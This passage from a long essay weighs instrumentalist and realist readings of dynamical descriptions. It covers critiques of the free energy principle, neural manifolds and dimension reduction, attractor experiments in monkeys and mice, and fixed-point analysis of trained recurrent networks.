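| A chain: external, sensory, active, internal, with equal influence both ways | No | 0 |

In the fourth row, another of Biehl and colleagues' examples, there is a perfect Markov blanket, but the inside and outside act on each other directly. This is a problem for anyone who infers a boundary from a blanket. The philosopher Andy Clark had cautiously written that finding a Markov blanket indicates "some kind of boundary" in the system.

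The chain in the last row meets both requirements, but its active variable no longer affects the external one, and its sensory variable no longer affects the internal one. Biehl and colleagues reached such a chain by adding a further condition from later versions of the theory, and they doubt that its middle variables should be called "sensory" and "active".

That further condition concerns the circling part of the motion. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) derives a condition that rules out circulation linking internal with external states. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues examined the simplest suitable systems, linear ones with noise and weak influences, and found that the conditions hold only in a very narrow range of cases. Circulation between groups of states disappears only if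 the influences between those groups are symmetrical. Animals don't seem to have this symmetry, since they take in matter and energy from their surroundings and treat inside and outside very differently.

Aguilera and colleagues think that a later step causes more trouble. The derivation shows that the *average* flow, given the state of the boundary, points down the slope of free energy, and then treats this as if it were the rate at which the most likely state changes. These can differ. For example, a room may be warming at some of the moments when its thermometer reads 21 degrees and cooling at others, so the average rate of change at that reading may well be zero. But at any one of those moments the room is either warming or cooling, depending on what has just happened.

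The two rates can be quite different. In weakly coupled systems that satisfy the ban on circulation, Aguilera and colleagues found that the average flow is zero, to a first approximation, while the most likely external state keeps moving. The rates agreed only when there was no noise and the agent sensed its surroundings without affecting them. In a simulation with six variables, a path that followed the average flow diverged from the real one, even with very little noise.

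Some recent versions of the principle claim only that systems behave, on average, as if they were making inferences. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to the claim that organisms in a population maximise their fitness on average, which may be true but is little help in predicting what a particular organism will do next.

Biehl and colleagues also refuted the central lemma of Friston's 2013 paper, which states that there is always a belief, fixed by the internal states alone, such that the system moves down the slope of the corresponding free energy. They gave one system for which no such belief exists, and another for which one exists but can be arbitrarily far from the belief Bayes' rule would give. Later versions avoid this problem by tying the belief to the *most likely* internal state given the boundary. Biehl and colleagues point out that this is a different theory. In it, one can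 calculate the belief from the boundary states without looking at the internal ones, so it is unclear why anybody should say that the inside of the system holds the belief.

Both critiques have limits. Aguilera and colleagues studied linear systems and only expect nonlinear ones to do no better. Biehl and colleagues leave open whether someone can repair the argument, and they exempt models built on the assumption that an agent minimises free energy.

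### The defenders' answers

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, concede an ambiguity that Aguilera and colleagues had found but dispute their handling of surprise and free energy. Other researchers, whose work *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites, have turned to "weak" Markov blankets in systems with very many variables and few connections. This approach is sensible because a brain is much more like such a system than like four variables in a loop. In taking it, though, they concede that they should look for a blanket that holds only approximately.

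In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022, revised June 2025), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston respond to the charge of confusing map and territory. They argue that the free energy principle is a theory of "inferences of inferences", a scientist's map of things that look as if they had maps of their own. Talk of maps in the territory is therefore part of the theory's subject, not a mistake. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) adds that the principle keeps track of how a model depends on the thing modelled, which makes some calculations about coupled systems easier. An instrumentalist can accept both points, because a map of things that look as if they had maps leaves open whether they have any.

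In *The Physics of 'As If'*, a comment on Kirchhoff's 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, Friston argues that "as if" marks a mathematical equivalence. An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity, and at that scale the description is exact, although someone landing on the moon needs to know about the craters. Friston holds that describing the activity of large groups of neurons as inference is exact in the same way.

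Kirchhoff, in *Response to Karl Friston*, accepts the equivalence but says that the moon's path is exact only in a theoretical vacuum. He compares the free energy principle to Galileo's argument that a ball released on one side of a U-shaped track will rise to the same height on the other. Real balls fall short because of friction and air, so Galileo's law is valid in an idealised model, and Kirchhoff thinks the same is true of the free energy principle. In a comment below the reply, a reader objects that Galileo only removed physical factors, whereas calling neural activity "inference" adds content.

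Galileo's law also has an advantage over the free energy principle, because polishing the track makes the ball rise closer to its starting height and the system is still a ball on a track. In the four-variable system, weakening the influences improves the blanket, but the internal variable then registers less of what happens outside. At the limit, the blanket is perfect and the internal variable registers nothing outside it. A realist who relies on approximation has to show that there is a middle range where the conditions hold well enough and the agent still senses and acts.

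### Conditions and nature claims

A theorem about a certain kind of system supports a claim about what people are only if people are systems of that kind. Aguilera and colleagues remarked that there were few examples of anyone carrying out all the steps for a specific, well-studied system. Until someone does so for an animal, the claim about its nature is only that one can describe it as inferring if it has a steady state, a Markov blanket and the right sort of circulation.

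The finger model also depended on approximations, but experimenters could test it by measuring relative phase directly. Surprise, however, is calculated from the probabilities of the system's states, which come from how the system behaves. The claim that a system moves down its own surprise is therefore uncomfortably close to Chater and Hahn's rule that a Turing machine always moves by one unit, which no such machine could break.

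The dispute matters less for particular models, which can be tested against data. Thomas Parr and colleagues (2019) recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they searched a simple scene, then compared several models of how the brain might predict what the next glance would show. According to Bruineberg and colleagues, Parr's team scored each model on how well it predicted both kinds of data, with a penalty for complexity. The results favoured changes in the coupling between two attention networks during the search. Further recordings could overturn this claim about brains, but it doesn't depend on any general proof of the free energy principle.

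## Evidence from recorded brain activity

Neuroscientists can now record from hundreds or thousands of nerve cells at once. Many describe the results much as Kelso described the movement of two fingers, using a few collective quantities that change together under a rule. Unlike the valences in Decision Field Theory, these quantities come from direct measurements, and experimenters can disturb the cells being recorded. But deriving the quantities takes a lot of calculation, which can reveal patterns in the recordings but can also introduce patterns that weren't there.

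### From spikes to a path

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. To follow a group of neurons, researchers divide a recording into short time-steps and count each neuron's spikes in each step. Three neurons might give these counts:

| Step | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

Each row is a point in a state space with one axis per neuron, and the rows in order trace a path.

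Here C always equals A plus B, so all four points lie on one flat plane, and two numbers are enough to locate the activity on it. The activity of real neurons never fits a rule this exactly, but it is correlated, so the path often stays close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Methods that look for such surfaces are called dimension reduction, and the most familiar is principal component analysis (PCA). *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) explains that PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Researchers usually keep the first few directions and treat the rest as noise.

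A neural manifold is a surface on which the joint activity of a group of neurons lies. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds* sets three conditions: activity stays on the surface, the surface is smooth and continuous, and it has fewer dimensions of its own than there are neurons. The surface can be curved. For example, mice have neurons in the thalamus that each fire when the animal faces a particular direction. The joint activity of these neurons lies on a ring that twists through many dimensions, but a single angle is enough to specify a position on the ring.

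### Two principles

In *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, Humphries (2020) draws a distinction that resembles van Gelder's between knowledge and nature. On the weak principle, dimension reduction is a convenient way to make sense of complicated data. On the strong principle, it shows how the circuit works, because the brain uses many unreliable neurons to run a system with a few variables. A neuron that fires before left turns would then be contributing a lot to the path that means "left", rather than being "tuned" to left turns.

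Humphries collects evidence for the strong principle that does not come from dimension reduction. Destroying a few neurons often makes little difference to what a circuit does. The strengths of connections between neurons keep changing, yet the collective signals for different reaches in a monkey's motor cortex can stay stable for weeks or years. Some neurons in the leech take part in both swimming and crawling, as one would expect if the population could switch between two attractors. None of this evidence is decisive. For example, a brain with several spare copies of each specialised neuron would also survive the loss of a few.

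The evidence against the strong principle is mixed. When researchers showed 2,800 natural images to mice and recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex, no small set of dimensions could capture the responses. This counts directly against the principle, at least for that area. Humphries also asks why the mouse cortex has 117 types of neuron, and why single neurons can perform complex computations in their branches, if a few collective variables carry out the computation. This objection seems weaker, because a mechanical clock also has dozens of specialised parts, yet a single variable describes the position of its hands.

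Humphries concludes that the brain follows both principles, and that the best evidence for the strong one comes from circuits that control simple movements or track simple quantities such as heading. A realist can easily accept this, because the strong principle, read as a claim about nature, may well be true of some circuits and not others.

### How many dimensions?

Different methods give different estimates of a manifold's dimension. Perich (2026) argues in *Dimensionality* that much of this variation is harmless, although it makes the dimension look like a product of the analysis. The example is a recording of more than a hundred grid cells, neurons in a rat's brain that fire at regularly spaced places as the animal moves. The full state space has one dimension for each cell. PCA found that the activity mostly occupied about six dimensions. A method that allows for curved surfaces found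 a torus, the surface of a doughnut, on which two numbers specify a position.

Perich calls all three answers valid because they answer different questions. The first is the number of recorded neurons, the second is the number of dimensions of the flat space that the surface occupies (its embedding dimension), and the third is the number of directions in which one can move along the surface (its intrinsic dimension). Two towns can likewise be 20 kilometres apart in a straight line and 30 by road without distance being a fiction.

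The choice of time-step causes more trouble because it changes the estimated dimension of the data. Suppose two neurons each fire 10 spikes a second on average, at random moments, and share a slow drift in their rates with a standard deviation of 3 spikes a second. When spikes are counted in one-second steps, the correlation between the neurons is about 0.47. In steps of a hundredth of a second it is about 0.009, because random timing then accounts for nearly all the variation in the counts. With weaker correlations, more dimensions are needed to describe the data. Humphries found this effect in 95 neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia*, where the estimated dimension fell as the time-step grew.

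The same recording can support different interpretations. In about 10,000 neurons from mouse visual cortex, 128 components accounted for some 86% of the variance during spontaneous activity. The researchers who made the recording called this high-dimensional. Humphries points out that 128 is about 1% of the possible maximum, and that the count may be too high because the method assumes flat surfaces, or too low because each time-step lasted half a second.

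The number of dimensions found also depends on the task. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* notes that activity may look low-dimensional because most experiments are simple, or because the wiring keeps it that way. A monkey that only ever reaches for eight targets may use only a few of the activity patterns its motor cortex can produce. "Motor cortex has ten dimensions" is therefore a definite claim only when someone specifies the task, the time-step, the kind of dimension and how much of the variation must be captured.

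### Patterns that the analysis supplies

Dimension reduction can also find structure where there is none. If the firing rates of a thousand neurons each drift at random, with no connections or shared input, the first principal component of a long recording will account for about 61% of the variation and the second for about 15%. Two dimensions therefore seem to capture three quarters of the population's activity. The first component looks like half a cycle of a wave and the second like a full cycle, and plotting them against each other produces a neat curve.

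The waves in the example appear because slow drifts resemble one another, although no individual neuron follows a wave. Most drifting neurons are more active at one end of the recording than the other, and half a wave summarises that tendency well. In 2023 the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn proved that PCA can produce such phantom oscillations whenever data are smooth or contain the same pattern shifted in time. Most neural recordings have at least one of these properties. Dyer and Kording conclude that dimension reduction picks out particular statistical features of the data, which need not match the most intuitive explanation.

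A common safeguard is to shuffle each neuron's recording and check whether the pattern remains. Simple shuffling would fail here because it destroys the smoothness along with any real coordination, so the drifting neurons would look far more organised than their shuffled versions. A fair comparison needs artificial data that keep each neuron's smoothness and remove only the coordination between neurons.

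A similar problem lies behind a long dispute over motor cortex. In 2012 Mark Churchland and colleagues reported that when monkeys reach for a target, the path of activity in motor cortex rotates through state space. They took this as a sign that motor cortex is a dynamical system that generates the rhythms from which muscle commands are built. Critics replied that neurons firing one after another would give the same picture. If a neuron's rate varies as cos(t − θ), where θ sets the time of its peak, then

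cos(t − θ) = cos θ cos t + sin θ sin t

Every neuron's activity is then a mixture of the same two signals, cos t and sin t, which make a circle when plotted against each other. The circle appears whether the neurons drive one another or an outside signal reaches them in turn.

The rotations are probably more than an artefact of smoothing. Motor cortex shows them strongly when monkeys reach but not when they grasp objects, and a neighbouring area, the supplementary motor area, lacks them during reaching. If the analysis turned any smooth recording into a rotation, it should have produced rotations in all three cases. But even if the rotations are real, their cause is still uncertain. *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation* investigates the cause using small differences between repeated trials. Whether a chance deviation from the average path dies away, grows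 or turns is evidence about the circuit's own dynamics, whereas the average path also reflects the circuit's inputs. In the prefrontal cortex of monkeys making decisions with eye movements, the analysis suggested that strong rotations came from inputs from other areas.

### "As real as chairs and tables"

The neuroscientist Juan Gallego takes a realist view in the podcast interview *BI 234 Juan Gallego* (Brain Inspired, 2026). He holds that neural manifolds are as real as chairs and tables and that they have causal power over what an animal does. A chair is a collection of atoms, and he suspects that if people had seen atoms first, they might have said that chairs were not real.

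He argues that manifolds are real because they persist when other things change. In a monkey that knows a task, the manifold looks the same two years later, although the electrodes no longer record the same neurons. The ring-shaped manifold that represents a mouse's heading keeps its shape during sleep, when there is no heading to track. Gallego's group also compared manifolds among monkeys doing the same reaching task, and among mice. The manifolds were similar, and more so when the animals moved more similarly.

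These comparisons require a mathematical transformation that lines up one animal's activity with another's. A sufficiently flexible transformation could make anything match, as Putnam argued with his example of a rock. Gallego's best answer is a control experiment in which two monkeys doing the same task had more similar manifolds than one monkey doing two closely related wrist tasks on the same day, even though the neurons in the second comparison were the same. The transformation evidently doesn't erase every difference. But the control also shows how closely the manifold follows the task, so it alone can't show that the manifold comes from the brain's wiring. The recordings from sleeping mice are better evidence for that.

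As evidence of causal power, Gallego cites work by his colleague Joe Paton's group. Rats heard two tones and reported whether the interval between them was longer or shorter than 1.5 seconds. Between the tones, activity in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, followed the same path every time, at a speed related to the rat's sense of how much time had passed. When the researchers cooled the striatum slightly, activity moved more slowly along the path, and the rats judged that less time had passed. Warming it had the opposite effect.

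The experiment shows that the speed of striatal activity affects a rat's judgement of time. This is good evidence for a dynamical process in van Gelder's narrower sense, since rates of change affect behaviour. However, cooling slows every neuron in the area, so someone considering only individual neurons could predict the same result. When the interviewer raised this, Gallego answered that a manifold can be reduced to neurons, but that nobody could foresee the manifold without looking at the neurons together. An instrumentalist could accept this answer, since it is a claim about knowledge.

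The claim that a manifold causes something is also ambiguous. Gallego defines a manifold as a mathematical object that captures the states open to a population, given its constraints. If a goat is tied to a post by a four-metre rope, the circle it can graze is real, and we can use it to predict where the goat will be, but the rope stops the goat. Likewise, the wiring and chemistry of a circuit keep activity on the manifold. The *position* of the activity on the manifold is a better candidate for a cause, as relative phase was for the fingers.

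Gallego is fairly confident that manifolds are the right level at which to describe neural function, but much less confident that anyone will find an understandable way to connect them to activities like making art or deciding what to cook.

### Learning inside and outside the manifold

Interventions can test these claims more directly than recordings. In an early example described by Humphries, Kevin Briggman and colleagues studied the neurons involved in a leech's swimming and crawling. They first found neurons whose activity differed sharply between the two behaviours, but changing the voltage of those neurons had no effect on which behaviour occurred. They then chose the neuron that contributed most to separating the two behaviours' paths in the reduced space. Lowering its voltage biased the leech's nervous system towards swimming, and raising it towards crawling.

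The result suggests that the reduced description revealed something causally important that ordinary tuning had not. But the experimenters changed only a single neuron, so a defender of the weak principle can say that dimension reduction was an excellent tool for finding a control switch.

*Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler, Quick and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a manifold limits what a population of neurons can do. Two monkeys used a brain-computer interface to move a cursor to one of eight targets with motor cortex activity alone. Each day the researchers recorded 85 to 91 units (a unit is the spikes picked up by one electrode) and found a flat ten-dimensional manifold. They set up a mapping from activity to cursor velocity that the monkey could use well, then changed it without warning.

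The three neurons in the table above illustrate the two kinds of change. Suppose the cursor's speed at first depends on A minus B. A *within-manifold* change might make it depend on A plus B, which the monkey can control by using its existing activity patterns for new purposes. An *outside-manifold* change might make the speed depend on C minus A minus B. This has always been zero, so the cursor will not move until the relationship among the neurons changes. The real changes were less extreme, and the researchers matched the two kinds so that they disrupted control by similar amounts at first.

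Monkeys had 600 trials with a new mapping in one case and 400 in the other. They largely regained control after within-manifold changes (42 analysed sessions) but stayed impaired after outside-manifold ones (54 sessions). When the original mapping returned, the monkeys briefly did worse only after within-manifold changes, a sign that they had learned something they now had to undo. Sadtler and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations. For example, the two kinds of mapping were equally far from the original and required similar changes in the tuning of individual neurons.

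They conclude that low-dimensional descriptions are more than visualisation tools, because "they can reveal causal constraints on the activity expressed by networks of neurons". This seems justified, since there is no obvious reason why a mere summary of past activity would predict which new skills a monkey could learn that afternoon. The result is roughly what one would expect if something held the activity within its usual range.

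The study by Sadtler and colleagues doesn't establish that the dimension of motor cortex is ten. Their best estimate varied from 4 to 16 between days, and they explicitly decline to say what the true dimension is. They think another number in the same range would probably have given similar results.

The location of the constraint is also uncertain. *Learning by neural reassociation*, a follow-up by Golub, Sadtler and colleagues with three monkeys, found that the animals learned the easier mappings by reusing a fixed repertoire of patterns, attaching old patterns to new movements. This could be because the wiring of motor cortex permits no other patterns, or because the areas that send signals to it can't quickly learn to send different ones. The constraint isn't permanent, since Emily Oby and colleagues reported in 2019 that monkeys could produce new patterns outside the manifold after several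 days of training. The strong principle can accommodate this if it allows the system that a circuit implements to change with learning.

### Running the path backwards

A manifold specifies which states activity can reach, but not the order in which it reaches them. That depends on the rule of change, which in a simple form is

dx/dt = f(x) + u

where x is the state of the population, f is what the circuit does by itself, and u is input from elsewhere. If f dominates, activity should run through a sequence of states in one direction only, however much the animal would benefit from reversing it. A reversed path goes through exactly the same states, so staying on the manifold would be no obstacle.

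In 2025 Oby, Alan Degenhart and colleagues published a test of this prediction, again using monkeys and a brain-computer interface in motor cortex. According to Pecchia, in *The one-way paths of neural population activity*, they gave the monkeys visual feedback on their own neural activity and rewarded them for going against its natural time course, including by running it in reverse, but the monkeys could not do it. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025) reports the same failure for sideways paths, even after extended practice.

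The experiment partly answers the worry about artefacts. If the path's direction had come only from the analysis, the monkeys could have reversed it when they had a reason to. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, cautiously concludes that these dynamics may both reflect and constrain how the brain computes. The experiment's limits are similar to those of the learning study. Byron Yu, one of the senior researchers, says only that the sequences are obligatory over one to two hours. The monkeys' failure also can't separate f from u with certainty, since signals from other areas might arrive in a fixed order. The one-way rule would then belong to a larger circuit that includes motor cortex.

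The result gives van Gelder only limited support, because a digital computer also goes through its states in a fixed order, and someone who could only see its memory on a screen would also fail to run the program backwards. One-way paths support the claim that neural activity follows a rule, but to show that the rule is quantitative, an experimenter has to vary how far a state is displaced, or how fast it changes, and find that the amount matters.

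### Pushing cells along a line and off it

Experiments on aggression in mice come closer to doing this. A line attractor is a row of resting states. If something pushes the system along the row, it stays where it ends up, and if something pushes it off the row, it returns. A circuit of this kind could hold a quantity, such as how angry an animal is, at any level for some time. In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) report activity that fits this description, recorded deep in the brains of male mice during fights. But a fight provokes the animal continuously, so the activity might have persisted only because the provocation did.

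The way to find out is to push the activity oneself. Suppose a pulse of light moves it by one unit, and three pulses arrive ten seconds apart. Suppose also that a displacement along the line takes 100 seconds to fall to 37% of its size, while one off the line takes 2 seconds. These invented numbers give:

| Moment | Displacement along the line | Displacement off the line |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the first pulse | 1.00 | 1.00 |
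| Just after the second | 1.90 | 1.01 |
| Just after the third | 2.72 | 1.01 |
| 40 seconds later | 1.83 | 0.00 |

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. The same region showed line-attractor activity in mice that were held still while they watched other mice fight, so the researchers could image the neurons and stimulate chosen ones with light. When they stimulated neurons that contributed to the line, the effects of successive pulses added up and persisted. When they pushed activity off the line, it quickly returned to the line. Neurons that contributed to the line also tended to excite one another, and mice with more of these connections had more stable attractors.

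A recording of undisturbed activity can't provide this kind of evidence for an attractor. The experiment also supports van Gelder's narrower claim, because the size of the displacement and the time since the last pulse both affected what happened next. Like any real line attractor, this one is approximate. Its activity eventually fades, so the term describes it well over seconds or minutes but not over days.

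It is less certain that the line encodes *aggression*. The mice were held still and couldn't attack, so the experiment tested how the neurons respond to a push, but not whether the push makes a mouse more inclined to fight. The interpretation of the line as aggression rests on the earlier link between the activity and fighting.

### From manifolds to wiring

Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, think that manifolds alone give only a descriptive model, a complaint that resembles the mechanists' objection to the finger equation. Langdon and colleagues add that such a description can't generate testable predictions without links to causal mechanisms. That goes too far, since Sadtler and colleagues derived a prediction from the manifold without knowing how the neurons were connected. But one can't predict from a manifold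 what will happen if a particular connection is altered, and Langdon and colleagues' examples are more persuasive on this point.

Realists' best case is the fruit fly's sense of direction. A set of neurons arranged in a circle holds a single "bump" of activity, which moves around the circle as the fly turns. Theorists had proposed how such a ring could work more than twenty years earlier. In their account, neighbouring neurons excite one another, which sustains the bump, while widespread inhibition prevents a second one. Other neurons push the bump clockwise or anticlockwise when the animal turns. Biologists later traced the connections neuron by neuron and found the predicted cells. When researchers used light to create a second bump, the first disappeared. This example also eases Humphries's worry about cell types, because several specialised types together maintain a one-dimensional variable.

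In most of the mammalian brain, neurons with a given role are scattered and respond to mixtures of things, so no such ring is visible in the wiring. Langdon and colleagues suggest looking for simple structure hidden in the connection strengths. In the simplest case, the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is a product, m_i n_j, of one number for the receiver and one for the sender. In a network of 1,000 neurons, 2,000 numbers then determine the strengths of all one million possible connections.

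A simplified version shows why this matters for realism. Let r_i be the activity of neuron i, and suppose that it fades by itself while the other neurons drive it:

dr_i/dt = −r_i + m_i κ, where κ = n_1 r_1 + n_2 r_2 + …

The neurons affect one another only through the single number κ, so two states with the same κ produce the same drive. If s is the sum of all the products m_i n_i, then κ changes at the rate (s − 1)κ. When s is exactly 1, κ stays at whatever value it is given, while any disturbance that leaves κ unchanged dies away, so the network has a line attractor. When s is 0.99, κ decays a hundred times more slowly than those other disturbances, and the network has an approximate line attractor.

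In such a network, κ would govern the neurons in the same strong sense that is debated for relative phase, and dimension reduction could find it. Nobody knows how often brains are wired this way. Langdon and colleagues stress that low-dimensional activity may have other sources, and that different reduction methods can extract different manifolds from the same recording. In artificial networks trained on a decision task, two methods led to contradictory conclusions about how the network treated irrelevant information, and perturbing the networks directly supported only one of them.

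Different wiring can also produce the same manifold. Rodent head-direction cells seem to lack the strong mutual excitation that sustains the fly's bump, and models suggest that a suitable pattern of inhibition could maintain a ring instead. A realist can therefore believe in the ring after testing it by interventions, even without knowing which circuit produces it, much as one can believe in antiphase without knowing how the fingers are linked. In the fly, there is now good evidence for both the ring and the circuit. In the monkey's motor cortex, the interventions are evidence of real limits on which patterns occur and in what order, at least over a few hours, but they don't yet show which equations produce those limits or whether the limits arise in motor cortex alone.

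## Recurrent networks, where every variable can be inspected

Researchers know a recurrent neural network's update rule and every weight, whereas nobody knows which equations keep activity in a monkey's motor cortex on its one-way path. They can copy the network, start it in any state, nudge one unit by a thousandth and watch what follows. This settles the nature claim at the lowest level, but it is still open whether an attractor, or some other description with far fewer variables, captures what produces the network's behaviour. Researchers can check any such description against the full rule, which they cannot do for a brain.

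### Does a network meet van Gelder's definition?

Van Gelder's narrower definition requires that distances between states matter to behaviour and can be specified without first knowing how the system behaves. The ordinary distance between two activation vectors meets both requirements. The network's update rule is smooth, so slightly different states have slightly different successors, and the distance can be calculated from the units' values alone.

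These networks usually run on digital computers, and van Gelder held that a computer simulating a dynamical system only produces descriptions of it. This seems too strict for a trained network. A computer running a memory network actually stores an item and gives it back later. An activation of 0.73 is made up of digits, but changing it to 0.74 shifts the next activations by correspondingly small amounts. In van Gelder's scheme, the machine would then be electrical at one level, digital at the next and quantitative at the level where it does its task. It would still differ from a brain, because the network's behavior depends on the number of steps and not on how much real time passes, so pausing the computer for an hour between two steps changes nothing.

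Even if all this is right, it doesn't confirm the dynamical hypothesis, which van Gelder restricted to natural agents. But recurrent networks are still useful to the dispute, because neuroscientists can take the methods they use to infer attractors in brains from recordings and models, and try them on networks, where they can check the answer.

### Finding the states where nothing moves

The smallest recurrent network has one unit, whose next value is

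h → tanh(wh)

where w is the weight with which the unit feeds back on itself, and tanh is a function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. When w is 1.5 there are three fixed points, at 0 and at about 0.859 and −0.859.

The slope of the rule at a fixed point, w(1 − h²), is the factor by which each step multiplies a small deviation. The dividing line between stable and unstable is therefore a factor of 1, rather than the slope of 0 that applied to the fingers, which move continuously. At ±0.859 the slope is 0.39, so a deviation of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.04 and then to about 0.015. At 0 the slope is 1.5, so a small deviation grows by half at each step. A unit that starts at 0.1 climbs to 0.853 within ten steps, and one that starts at −0.1 falls to −0.853, so the unit can store either of two values indefinitely.

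With hundreds of units, nobody can find the fixed points by inspection. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a way to search for them. For a network that works in steps, one defines

q(h) = ½|F(h) − h|²

where F is the update rule and the bars stand for the length of a vector. This quantity is zero at a fixed point and small wherever the network barely moves. The search starts from states that the network visits while doing its task and adjusts each one to make q smaller. Simply running the network would find only the stable fixed points, because it moves away from the others.

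The next step is to linearise the rule around each point found, as one does with the finger equation. This gives a matrix, or table of numbers, whose *eigenvalues* correspond to the slope in that equation. Each eigenvalue belongs to a pattern of activity, and its size is the factor by which a small deviation in that pattern grows or shrinks per step. The deviation dies away if the size is below 1, grows if it is above 1, and persists if it is very close to 1. A pair of complex eigenvalues means the deviation also rotates. A fixed point that attracts in some directions and repels in others is called a saddle.

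Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on a task called the 3-bit flip-flop. Brief pulses of +1 or −1 arrive at random times on three input channels, and each of three outputs must keep showing the sign of the last pulse on its own channel. The network must therefore hold one of eight memories. They searched for fixed points from 600 starting states and found 26. Eight were attractors, one for each memory, and sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction.

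Sussillo and Barak then tested whether the saddles were involved in switching between memories. For one transition, they gradually raised the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the network came closer to a saddle before returning to the old memory, until at some pulse size it switched to the new one.

A realist can draw considerable support from these results. Training specified only the desired outputs, so nobody built in the attractors or saddles, and the graded pulses tested what one of the saddles does. The search also found two fixed points, each with four unstable directions, that connect memories but serve no obvious purpose. These are just as real as the others, so finding a feature in the state space is not enough to show that it contributes to the behaviour.

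### When an attractor is only slow

If the weight of the single unit is reduced to 0.99, the two memory states disappear and the only fixed point left is 0, which attracts every other value. The unit approaches 0 very slowly, though. If it starts at 0.1, it is still at 0.088 after ten steps, so the unit works quite well as a memory in a task of that length. It takes about a hundred steps to fall to a third of its starting value, and is below 0.001 after five hundred.

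This unit is better described as a leaky version of a line attractor, because every small value is nearly a resting state. Saying that it has an attractor at 0.1 implies both that it stays where it is put and that it returns to 0.1 after a disturbance. The first claim is approximately true over ten steps, with an error of 12%, but false over five hundred. The second is not even approximately true, because if something pushes the unit from 0.10 to 0.12, it sinks slowly from 0.12, and nothing about 0.10 draws it back. An instrumentalist may still say "attractor" because the word is convenient for short tasks. A realist can say something true by adding the timescale and the size of the error.

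Large networks do this too. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, so it had to remember two quantities. A perfect solution would be a plane attractor, which is a sheet of fixed points. The trained network instead had a sheet of *slow points*, where q was tiny but not zero, and only two true fixed points. A normal trial lasted about 30 seconds, and the drift along the sheet became obvious only when Sussillo and Barak ran the network for 1,000 seconds. They argue that a slow point can be "completely adequate", since few realistic tasks need infinite memory.

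They also tested the simplified description by replacing the network with a patchwork of linear rules, each taken from the nearest slow point, and comparing how the two responded to a pulse. The patchwork stored the new pulse accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but its error in shifting the previous pulse to its new place in memory was eleven times as large. Realists are often vague about what "approximately true" means, but here the quality of the approximation can be measured, and it differs between two parts of the same task.

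### A mechanism that fitted too easily

In 2013 Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues used this method to propose how a monkey's brain works. Their monkeys watched a cloud of moving, coloured dots and had to report either the main direction of movement or the main colour, depending on a cue. Signals about both features reached the prefrontal area that the researchers recorded, so the brain had not blocked the irrelevant feature earlier. The researchers trained a recurrent network on a version of the task, found similar activity in it, and looked for its fixed points.

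In each context the network had an approximate line attractor, and the position of the network's state along the line recorded the evidence so far. A pulse of evidence pushed the state off the line. As the state relaxed back, it landed either further along or where it had started, depending on the context. The network could therefore receive both features but accumulate only one.

The idea is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose a pulse of colour evidence pushes the state a units along the line and b units off it, and each unit off the line carries the state c units further along as it relaxes. The lasting effect of the pulse is then a + cb. There are several ways to make that effect 0.5 when colour matters and zero when it doesn't:

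| What the context changes | a, b, c when colour matters | a, b, c when motion matters | When the contexts start to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the network relaxes | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 | Gradually, as the state relaxes |
| The part of the input off the line | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | Gradually, as the state relaxes |
| The part of the input along the line | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | At once |

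The top row is the 2013 proposal. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (Pagan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) proved that every network that does the task with a line attractor pointing the same way in both contexts uses some mixture of the three rows. It also found that the existing recordings and models were compatible with any mixture. Mante and Sussillo worked on both this paper and the 2013 proposal. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted models directly to monkeys' prefrontal activity. A model in which the context changed the recurrent dynamics did as well as one in which it subtly changed the inputs.

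The difference matters for working out where in the brain the context takes effect. If the context changes how the network relaxes, it must act in the decision area itself, but if it changes the inputs, it could act upstream.

Pagan and colleagues then trained rats on a similar task with sounds. The rats heard a rapid series of clicks and had to judge either which side most of them came from or whether most were high or low in pitch. Because the experimenters knew the exact moment of each click, they could estimate how quickly its effect began to differ between contexts, which the last column of the table describes. The rats all performed well, but they seemed to use considerably different mixtures. The theory also predicted that a rat's neural activity and its pattern of choices would vary together, and they did.

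A better experiment in rats distinguished three mechanisms that had fit the earlier data equally well. This suggests that the earlier tie was not a reason to stop asking which mechanism is real, though an instrumentalist might have taken it as one. Distinguishing the mechanisms required dropping the assumption that all animals use the same one. The analysis cannot confirm the line attractor itself, because it assumes one from the start.

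### What networks share, and why

Pagan and colleagues also found that standard training produces networks in only one corner of the triangle of possible mixtures. A resemblance between a trained network and a brain may therefore be partly due to the training method. To find out what depends on choices such as the training method, researchers have to train many networks.

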